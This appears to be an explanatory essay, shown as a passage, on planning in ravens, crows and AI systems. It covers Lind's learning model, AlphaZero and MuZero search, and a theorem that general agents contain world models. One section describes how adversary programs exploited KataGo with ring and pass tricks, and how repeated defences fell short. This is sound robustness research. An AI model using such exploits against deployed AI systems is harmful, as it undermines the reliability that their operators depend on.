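In its first training trial, a raven sees the stone, takes it, comes to the box, uses the stone and gets food. Lind starts every action at $v = 1$. This example assumes that every situation starts at $w = 0$ and ignores the small penalty he attaches to each action. Taking the stone leads only to the box, which has no value yet, so the value of taking it falls to $1 + 0.2(0 + 0 - 1) = 0.8$. Using the stone leads to food, so the value of using it rises to $1 + 0.2(6 + 0 - 1) = 2$. The food also raises the value of the box from 0 to $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$.

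On the second trial, taking the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, and its value goes up to $0.8 + 0.2(1.2 - 0.8) = 0.88$. Value keeps moving back along the chain in this way, and after eight trials taking the stone is worth about 3.15. Meanwhile, five unrewarded experiences with a useless object lower the value of taking that object from 1 to about 0.33. In the model, the chance of each action is proportional to $e^{v}$. Offered the stone and three useless objects, the simulated raven therefore takes the stone with probability

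$$\frac{e^{3.15}}{e^{3.15} + 3e^{0.33}} \approx 0.85.$$

The real ravens took the right object 89% of the time. The simulated raven takes it on its first test, even though nothing in the calculation represents the box coming back in 15 minutes. So a correct first choice isn't good evidence of planning if training has already made the right object valuable.

Lind ran the model on 500 simulated animals. Like the real ravens, they did well in the first test, worse when the treat appeared, and almost perfectly in the last test. The many rewarded choices before the last test could explain the near-perfect scores without the shorter delay. The model also did worse on a similar study of apes than on the raven study, as the real animals had, apparently because the apes had less training and no chance to learn that the other objects were useless. When Lind removed $w$, the model failed. It came to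 prefer the treat, because taking a stone never brings food directly. Explaining the ravens' choices therefore requires only slightly more than the simplest kind of learning.

The match isn't exact. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did, and they also chose the treat over the token less often. The model has no action for storing an object, so it assumes that a raven still has the stone when the box returns, whereas the real ravens had to put the stone somewhere and fetch it. Perhaps a raven looks after any object it values, but Lind's simulation doesn't test that. Lind concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning as the full explanation, so ravens may still plan.

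Lind also reasonably finds it odd that AI researchers credit this family of learning rules with superhuman play at Go and chess, while many animal researchers dismiss them as too simple to explain a raven's behavior. Like the Pong program, the model repeats what has worked. But because value spreads back along the chain, it can repeat an action that led to a reward only several steps later, which from the outside looks much like working backwards from a goal.

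### Making every tool valuable

If one object has been rewarded more than the others, an experimenter can reward the use of several objects and vary which one is useful. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) did this in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. Their team included both supporters and critics of animal planning, and they registered their method in advance. They taught crows to use a stick for the tube, a stone for the platform and a hook for a food dispenser.

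Next, the crows learned a schedule of delays using only the tube. A crow saw the baited tube for a minute. Five minutes later, in the next compartment, it chose one of five objects on a tray (the three tools, a ball and a small piece of apple). Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the tube. In some trials the tube held only apple and the tray held meat, so the best choice was the meat.

In the test, the experimenters replaced the tube with either the platform or the dispenser, in alternation. The stick had earned more food than any other object during the timetable training, so a crow that chose by past reward would have picked it and been wrong every time. Four of the nine crows that started training reached this test. Three of them scored 9, 7 and 7 out of 10, where guessing would give about 2. The fourth, Saturn, scored 3. Judging by the names and descriptions, he was the same bird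 that had scored 20 out of 20 on Gruber's stick problem, so a perfect score on one repeated problem evidently didn't carry over to a test where the right answer kept changing.

This is much harder to explain by reward alone. Lind's model gives each object one value regardless of which device the bird has just seen, so it would need some memory of the device to match these results. Children under five also struggled with a similar test, choosing at random between two objects they had equal reason to like, even though they remembered which problem they had seen.

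Boeckle and colleagues accept that some doubt remains. The crows already knew that stones work the platform, so a crow could pass by remembering the platform it saw five minutes ago and picking the object that goes with it, without expecting to see the platform again. The researchers suggest a control in which the crow watches somebody remove or destroy the platform before being offered the tray. A crow that is preparing for the future should then take the apple, while one that matches tools to remembered devices would still take the stone, much as Wilsson's beavers piled mud on a loudspeaker.

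*Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes studies of animal planning as fiercely debated. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) argues that associative learning alone can't explain how birds behave, because chicks with no relevant experience can walk round a barrier to reach something they want. That is a good argument, but an inherited skill isn't evidence of planning. Replication is also a problem. Scrub jays seem to store food where they expect to get no breakfast the next day, but according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025), the result didn't hold for Canada jays.

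Success on a task with many steps is better evidence of planning when the animal knows the separate steps but has never had to put them together in that order. It shows little about planning if the animal has practised the whole chain, or if training has made each correct object attractive. The first few trials are the most informative, because later ones mix planning with learning. Lind recommends running such tests without reward, so that the animal can't learn the answer during the test.

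### Animal experiments for AI

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, which may have practised a task during training that its testers think is new. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated laboratory for this kind of test. An agent moves around a square, fenced arena 40 times its own width and tries to collect rewarding balls before time runs out. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes to recreate experiments on animals. One task holds the agent still while a green ball drops behind a wall. An agent that goes only towards balls it can see will fail, just as a crow that reacts only to what is in view should fail behind Gruber's screen.

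The main set contains 900 tasks, with three variants of each of 300 tests. The tasks are grouped into ten levels, from going to visible food up to using objects as tools. Over 60 entrants competed in the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, where the organisers kept the tasks secret. Developers could train their agents in the arena but not on the tests, so the agents met familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements.

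In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 of the tasks, four from each level. Each model tried every task three times. They compared the models with 59 children aged 6 to 10 who had played the same 40 tasks, and with the ten best agents from the competition. At each turn, a model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script that told the agent, for example, to move forward 10 units or turn left 90 degrees. The prompt explained the objects and how to deal with them, so the models didn't have to work out the rules themselves, as they would have to in ARC-AGI-3.

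The models completed some tasks on the two easiest levels, succeeded occasionally on a few others, and scored close to zero on the hardest. The children did better on every level. No model beat the competition agents, but on several hard levels the models and the agents all did so badly that the comparison means little. Adding an example of a successful run to the prompt made no consistent difference on the three easiest levels.

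These scores are for models from mid-2024 and don't measure what later models can do. They are hard to interpret even for that time. The children and the competition agents could adjust their movements continuously, while a language model received no new observations until its script had finished. A model that turned right round could miss a ball it had faced halfway through the turn, and models often steered slightly wide of a ball and had to come back for it. The models also had at most 30 scripts per task and started each attempt from scratch, whereas the children could learn as they went. A model that failed a tool task may have lacked a workable plan for using the tool, or it may have had the right plan but been unable to steer. Mecattaf and colleagues propose training models on simple navigation first, which would serve the same purpose as the crows' practice trials with sticks.

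## AlphaZero and MuZero, planners confined to a game

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. (Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board.) Before each move, AlphaZero works out where different moves would lead and prefers the ones with better results. This is planning, which is easier to identify in a program than in a crow because the program's designers wrote the procedure and published it. AlphaZero plans well enough to beat any human player, but each trained copy can play only one game because of what its designers fixed in advance.

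### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a board position $s$ and outputs $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the network. The list $\mathbf{p}$ gives each possible move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value $v$ estimates how the game will end, from $-1$ for a loss to $+1$ for a win.

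The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, improves on these guesses by looking ahead. Starting from the current position, the program follows one move, then a reply, then a reply to that, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. It can work out each position exactly because its designers gave it the rules. The network then estimates the value of the new position, and the program includes this estimate in the average for each move that led there. In training, it does this 800 times before choosing each move it plays.

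Because 800 is a tiny number compared with the possible continuations, the program has to choose its paths carefully. For each move available in a position, it stores the network's probability $P$, the number of visits so far $N$, and the average value $Q$ that those visits found. It follows the move with the highest score:

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

Here $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as $N$ grows.

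Suppose $c = 1.5$ and the program has made 100 visits, so the square root is 10. To keep the numbers simple, values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.52 | 9 / 81 = 0.111 | 0.631 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.50 | 4.5 / 20 = 0.225 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.5 / 2 = 0.750 | 1.150 |

The program explores C next. C has the lowest probability and the lowest average, but that average comes from a single visit and could easily be wrong. If further visits also return 0.40, C's score drops to about 0.70 after three of them, and the program switches to B. If one of them reveals a strong continuation, C's $Q$ rises and the program keeps exploring C.

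Silver and colleagues describe the rule only in words. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) give the exact version in their paper on AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. In that version, $c$ rises slightly with the number of visits, from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, even if another move has a higher score. If it stopped after the 100 visits in the table, it would play A. The bonus only affects which move the program examines next, so a move with few visits can be examined next without being the one the program plays.

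The averaging also reduces the effect of evaluation mistakes. Older chess programs trace the best play for both sides through the tree, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. AlphaZero averages over many positions, so its errors tend to cancel out unless the network makes the same mistake about all of them.

### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero's network starts with random numbers, and its first games are nonsense. It plays both sides, choosing every move by search. When a game ends, each position in it provides two lessons. One is the result $z$, which the network should have predicted. The other is the share of visits that each move received, written $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually a better guide than the network's first guess because it comes from looking ahead. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the following quantity:

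$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the visit shares from the search, and the third keeps the numbers in the network from growing too large. In the example above, the network's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the visit shares were 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The second term is therefore about 0.66, and it would fall to about 0.54 if the probabilities matched the visit shares. The improved network makes the next search better, and that search then provides a better training target for the network.

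AlphaZero's network learns somewhat like the ravens in Lind's model, in which the value of a reward spreads back to the actions that led to it. The network learns that certain positions tend to end in wins, and on its own it could pick moves by something like trained habit. KataGo, an open-source Go program that trains in much the same way, can compete with top professionals even without search. Search makes these programs planners because it compares the consequences of moves in a position that may never have occurred before.

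Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game and tested it in 100 games against a leading program.

| Game | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing an average of about 1,360 games per second. In play, it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, and won by being more selective about which positions it examined.

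According to the Chessprogramming wiki, people criticised the conditions of the chess match, and AlphaZero may have had better hardware. Later results answer most of the criticism. DeepMind ran a match of 1,000 games, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost six, according to Packt Hub. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that in games with unequal thinking time, Stockfish began to come out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero.

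### What MuZero learns for itself

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which position follows a move, which moves are legal and when the game is over. MuZero has to learn substitutes for all of these from experience. Its network has three components. The first, $h$, turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or the screen of a video game, into an internal code $s^0$. The second, $g$, takes an internal code and an imagined action and produces the next code, along with a prediction of any reward. The third, $f$, produces move probabilities and a value from a code, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The search works much as it does in AlphaZero, but it moves between codes instead of board positions.

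To train these components together, Schrittwieser and colleagues take a stretch of a recorded game, encode the starting position and run $g$ forward five steps using the actions MuZero took. They then compare the model's predictions with the rewards, search results and outcomes that followed. The training doesn't require the internal code to contain a picture of the board, so the code can leave out anything that doesn't help predict good moves and results.

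MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games. In Go, giving MuZero more time to plan with its learned model kept improving its play, up to 100 times its usual thinking time. In the Atari games, the benefit stopped at about 100 simulated paths, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. MuZero also did well at Atari with only a single simulated path, which involves almost no planning.

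MuZero therefore has a world model. Its designers built in a place for one, whereas a later theorem concerns whether any agent that reaches enough different goals must have one. But MuZero's model covers only the game it trained on, because it learns only from what happens in its training games. For example, MuZero receives a list of legal moves for the real position but not for imagined ones, so its search could include illegal moves. In practice, the network quickly learns not to suggest them because they never occur in its training games. Events outside the game never occur there either, so a chess-playing MuZero can't predict, for instance, that a prank call would tire its opponent.

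The model has other limits that would be serious in ordinary life. It predicts a single next state for each action, and Schrittwieser and colleagues leave uncertain outcomes to future work. They also don't address games with hidden information, such as poker. A tenant whose landlord hasn't mentioned that he is about to sell the flat faces both uncertain outcomes and hidden information.

### What the designers supply

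AlphaZero's chess network can only output moves from a fixed set of 4,672. Training can't extend that set, so the network lacks both the knowledge and the controls to act in the wider world. It can't play other board games either. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. In fact, it can't play Go at all, because the boards differ in size and AlphaZero encodes them in different formats. Only the training method carries over from game to game.

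MuZero replaces the rules with a learned model, which removes only some of the help a game provides. The rest is harder to replace because it comes from the game itself and not from the program.

| What the designers supply | In a shop | On a street |
|---|---|---|
| A list of legal moves | The owner can change a price, sue a supplier or close early, and nobody has a complete list | A driver mostly steers and brakes, but can also get out and ask for directions |
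| A perfect simulator, or endless trials | Each trial uses real customers and real money | Each trial puts real people at risk |
| One score | Profit counts, but so do the law, the staff and next year's trade | Speed, safety and the passengers' comfort can conflict |
| A full reset | An insulted customer may never come back | Nobody can undo a collision |

Researchers who wanted to use reinforcement learning outside games ran into these difficulties early. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists nine obstacles. Many real systems have no simulator, and building one can be extremely difficult, so an agent has to learn on the real system from a limited number of attempts. It also has to explore there by trying actions whose results are unknown, even though safety may matter much more than the score. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues write in a follow-up study, *An empirical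 investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), that much of the field's progress is hard to use in practice because it depends on assumptions that real systems rarely satisfy. They turned the difficulties into test problems and measured how the leading algorithms of the time performed on each.

The number of trials alone would rule out a direct copy of AlphaZero's training. If one trial of a shop were a week of trading, 44 million trials would take more than 800,000 years. An engineer could simulate the shop instead, but the agent would then learn whatever works on simulated customers. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because chess can be simulated exactly.

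Without a reset, a planner also has to deal with the results of its earlier mistakes. AlphaZero searches again at every move, so it recovers smoothly from an opponent's unexpected moves, and if it loses, the next game starts from a fresh board. But a shopkeeper who orders too much stock has to plan around what didn't sell. AlphaZero doesn't have to pass results between domains either, because everything it needs is on the board. It also searches forwards from a list of legal moves, which the tenant with the broken boiler didn't have.

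### The amateur strategy that beats KataGo

Even within its own game, a program like AlphaZero can have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, a Go program similar to AlphaZero. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing power that KataGo had used. It was otherwise a very weak player that human amateurs could beat.

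Go players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. The adversary's main strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

More search didn't solve the problem. The adversary still won 72% of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, probably because the network misevaluated rings in general. Its errors would then be in the same direction, so averaging couldn't remove them. KataGo had an exact model of the rules and could plan far ahead, but the quality of its plans depended on how accurately it evaluated the positions they led to.

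Wang and colleagues had first found a different trick, which got KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. That trick is weaker evidence because it depended on the scoring rules for computer Go and worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. They blocked it with a hand-written rule about passing, and the adversary they trained against the patched program learned to use the rings.

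The two programs also predicted their opponents differently. KataGo learns by playing itself, and its search assumes that the other player chooses moves as KataGo would. The adversary's search used a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In this limited sense it modelled its actual opponent, and it won despite being the weaker player.

The contest was unfair in one way, because the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo over and over and could query its network at will. Perhaps few human experts would do well against an opponent with those advantages. But a person who lost to the ring trick would soon learn to watch for it, while a frozen copy of KataGo can't learn between games, so the trick keeps working until somebody retrains it.

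### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer began retraining it in December 2022, starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions with dangerous rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the result and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The retrained KataGo defended well against the original adversary. But when they trained new adversaries, one found a larger, oblong version of the ring and won 56% of its games against a May 2024 network examining 65,536 positions per move. Another beat a December 2023 network without using rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then exploited a rule against repeating positions to revive a dead group.

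Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary, which had trained against this final version, still won 42% of its games even when KataGo searched heavily. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, won 81% when KataGo searched moderately. The defence did give some protection, since that adversary won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much.

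For the remaining defence, the researchers changed the network's design. KataGo's standard network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, but a new adversary still beat it in 78% of games. Self-play remains a plausible cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. The experiments don't prove this, since every program tested had learned by self-play.

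The adversaries' later versions of the ring look much alike to a person, and someone who can defend against one can defend against the others. KataGo had to learn to defend against each version almost separately. This failure to transfer within a single game is surprising, since both players can only place a stone or pass. The wasps that stopped inspecting their burrows after a few interruptions adapted more quickly, although their task was simpler.

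Tseng and colleagues didn't test any network later than May 2024, and training has continued since. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 describe the program as "continuing to improve" but don't mention rings. General improvement isn't good evidence that the flaw was fixed, because the May 2024 network was also stronger than its predecessors and still lost. It isn't known whether a new adversary would beat the current network.

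### The case for learning from experience

Some of the researchers behind these systems think the same approach can lead far beyond games. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, make this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that training on human text has made language models very general, but they expect the next generation of agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. Sutton had argued in 2019 that the biggest advances come from systems with little built-in knowledge and a lot of computing power, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company with a reported one billion dollars in initial funding, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

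The history of game programs partly supports them. Stockfish relied on features that chess experts had designed by hand, and in 2017 AlphaZero beat it without them. Two years later, MuZero matched AlphaZero without being given the rules. The other kinds of help might also prove unnecessary.

The amount of play needed to learn a game has already fallen. MuZero's best Atari results used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. A second version, which relearns from recordings of earlier play, used 200 million frames, or about 39 days. Its median score was lower but still about seven times the human level. Even so, 39 days of continuous play is a lot for one video game, and both versions learned in a setting where their mistakes could not affect other people.

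MuZero has also been used outside games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a version that controls data rates in video compression. This task is practical, but it suits the method well because a computer can compress the same video repeatedly and measure the result each time.

AlphaProof, a more ambitious example, applies the approach to mathematics. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an agent inspired by AlphaZero that looks for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean serves as the rules of the game by rejecting invalid steps, working out what remains to be proved after a valid one, and confirming when the proof is complete. The agent can abandon a failed attempt and start again without penalty.

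At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved another. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that together they reached silver-medal standard. The computation took several days, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). Nature Asia (2025) notes that Hubert and colleagues acknowledge limits on other kinds of difficult problem.

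AlphaProof is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on a board or an opponent. Mathematics is also much broader than Go, since a proof can draw on almost any idea that Lean can express. But proving theorems in Lean offers the same kinds of help as a game: legal steps, an exact simulator, a clear score and the chance to start over without consequences. Nothing comparable can check a letter to a landlord. The only real test is to send it, and a bad letter may change how the landlord reads the next one.

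AlphaProof also learned from more than its own experience, because the practice that made it strong depended on a model trained on human text. A Go program needs only an empty board and an opponent to practice endlessly, but a program that proves theorems needs theorems to work on. To supply them, a system based on Gemini, Google's language model, turned about one million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements.

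## A theorem on what reaching many goals requires

MuZero has a world model because its designers included a component for learning one. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model at all. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that perceive and act in a loop, without learning an explicit representation of the world. The idea is attractive because accurate models of real systems are very hard to learn, and some agents without a built-in model now handle a wide range of tasks.

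Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, however its designers built and trained it. Here, "contain" means that someone who knew what the agent would do for each goal could calculate approximately how the environment works.

### States, actions and goals

The theorem concerns a world that is always in one of a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state. When the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For example, if $s$ is a jammed machine, $a$ is pressing "restart", and $s'$ is the machine running, then $P_{ss'}(a)$ is 0.3 if restarting works three times in ten. A world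 model here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on how wrong each can be.

The simplest goal is to bring about a particular state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals consist of several such sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals, $n$, is the depth of the goal. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair takes a series of actions, each of which must have the right result before the robot goes on to the next. To choose well, the robot has to compare its chance of completing the repair with its chance of finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

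The theorem allows for an imperfect agent, whose failure rate, $\delta$, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed at a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed with probability at least $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. An agent is therefore not penalized for goals that no agent can reach reliably.

### How accurate the model has to be

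Suppose an agent achieves a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on every goal up to depth $n$, where $n$ is more than 1. Let $p$ stand for any one of the true probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of it, $\hat p$, and the error in that estimate has an upper limit:

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Some examples show how the limit behaves.

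| True probability | Failure rate $\delta$ | Depth $n$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 201 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 451 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |

Making the goals about four times as deep halves the error. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it can do even this on goals of depth 451, its model must be as accurate as that of the much more reliable agent at depth 51.

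In the last row, the error of 0.021 is twice the probability itself, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible and still meet the standard. A robot that is good at repairs by this measure might not know that the machine occasionally catches fire. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited goals need to know only the more common transitions. That is reasonable as mathematics, but in ordinary life some of the most important events are rare.

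### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals that amount to bets. Suppose an examiner wants to know what the robot's choices imply about the restart button, which really works with probability 0.3. The examiner sets a goal that involves 25 attempts at restarting the jammed machine. The robot can succeed in either of two ways:

- it raises its left arm, and then at most $k$ of the 25 attempts work
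- it raises its right arm, and then more than $k$ of them work

The robot has to raise an arm before its first attempt, so it can't wait to see the results. Each of the 25 attempts adds two sub-goals, pressing the button on the jammed machine and then getting a particular result. Raising the arm adds one more, so the depth is $2 \times 25 + 1 = 51$.

The robot should raise its right arm when $k$ is 0, since at least one restart will almost certainly work, and its left arm when $k$ is 24. The examiner tries the values in between to find where the robot switches. With a true probability of 0.3, the chance of at most six successes is 0.34 and the chance of at most seven is 0.51, so a perfect robot switches at $k = 7$. The examiner divides 7 by 25 and gets an estimate of 0.28.

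A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may pick the worse option at $k = 7$, because the two options' chances are so close, at 0.51 and 0.49. At $k = 8$ the chances are 0.68 and 0.32, so it must raise its left arm. It therefore switches at 7 or 8, and the examiner's estimate is either 0.28 or 0.32. Both estimates are much closer to the true value than the guarantee requires, which allows an error of 0.097 here because the formula has to cover less favourable cases.

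The examiner can obtain the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and result. Each time, the examiner needs to see only the robot's first move, and never has to watch it restart anything. The proof also uses far fewer goals than the theorem's premise suggests. For each probability, the agent has to be competent at only about as many goals as there are attempts, all of them variations on the same bet.

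This is a problem for the idea that the world is its own best model. The robot can see that the machine is jammed now, but not how often the restart button will work over the next 25 attempts, and it has to choose an arm before it can find out.

### Agents with immediate goals, or only one

The argument depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals that it must reach at the next step, even perfect choices do not narrow down the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to succeed. It would choose the same repair method whether the two options' chances of success were 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. In the extreme case used in the proof, every action has the same effects, so every choice is equally good and an examiner learns nothing about the probabilities from what the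 agent chooses.

An influential older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, is usually taken to prove something stronger, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the controller responds to each state in a fixed way, which might mean doing the same thing in every state. By that standard, a heater that is always on in a cold climate could count as a model of the weather.

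Game-playing programs fall outside the new theorem for a different reason. Winning at chess takes many steps, but it is one goal, and an examiner needs to see the agent's choices under several goals to determine how its environment works. AlphaZero can't be told to lose its queen and then trap the enemy king in a particular corner. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a program that only tries to win contains a model, or whether KataGo's network predicts the results of its moves when it plays without search.

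A chess program that could carry out any such request would come closer to meeting the premise, but it would only need to contain a model of chess. Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test.

Richens and colleagues also suggest that the theorem could help explain how intelligence evolved. An animal that has to get either-or navigation problems right the first time, because a mistake might kill it, would need a world model. That model could then support abilities such as planning and understanding others, so these abilities would not need a separate explanation such as the demands of social life. This is speculative, and the theorem applies only to animals that reach a wide range of goals. A beaver can use inherited routines to meet the few goals its ancestors needed to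 meet.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, then used a simplified version of the either-or questions to estimate the probabilities from the agents' choices.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked. For the agents with the most training, the average error was 0.066 when the goals went up to depth 10 and 0.031 when they went up to depth 600. For those with the least training, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, evidently because testing an agent on deeper goals can't recover knowledge it doesn't have.

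The experiment gives only limited support for the theorem's main claim, because the agents already had explicit world models and used them to choose their actions. The results show that the method can recover a world model from an agent's choices alone, but they don't show that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because it extracts models from agents that trained without one. In one experiment, agents learned to move a simulated arm to just four target positions. Agents with larger networks tended to perform better, and better-performing agents tended to contain more accurate models. The extracted models were also useful for training new policies to reach other goals. The correlation across network sizes is what we would expect from the theorem, but it can't show that good performance requires a good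 model, since a larger network could improve both independently.

### A world that never closes off

The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof needs both assumptions because the robot has to return to the same jammed machine 25 times, with the button equally likely to work each time. In effect, these assumptions give the agent something like a game's reset, which a tenant negotiating with a landlord doesn't have.

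Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent for the real world must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. They expect more realistic conditions to make this harder still. That may well be right, but they haven't proved it, because the real world doesn't meet their assumptions.

The theorem also assumes one failure rate for all goals up to the chosen depth, while real agents are more reliable on some goals than others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that looks only at the current state can't keep the same failure rate on goals of every depth. Small weaknesses multiply across sub-goals, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to achieve each of 69 independent sub-goals is less than half as likely to achieve them all. The original theorem still holds because it sets a maximum depth, but its premise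 is hard to satisfy when that depth is large.

Lu and colleagues therefore judge an agent's model one transition at a time. An agent that shops online needs to predict what happens when it logs in, selects an item and submits the order form, but it may be completely wrong about pages it never uses. Where the agent does well on goals that test a particular transition, one part of the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the original formula, and another part depends on $\delta$ and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. Their certification procedure requires the true probability as an input to check the agent's choices, so it is more useful for auditing an agent in a familiar environment than for learning about an unfamiliar one.

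Adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a warning light and low pressure always occur together in a boiler. An agent can plan well knowing only that they go together, not which causes the other. If somebody then removes the bulb while the pressure is low, the agent needs to know that the pressure is still low. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. An agent could therefore meet the newer theorem's conditions and still be unable to repair a plan when its surroundings change.

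### Chance and hidden information

In the original theorem, the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Random choices can hide what an agent knows. A robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, and an examiner would learn nothing from watching it. Cifuentes must therefore assume a failure rate below one half. The guarantee is also weaker. With a true probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the error can be as large as 0.19, compared with 0.105 before. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, a much smaller set than the original proof used.

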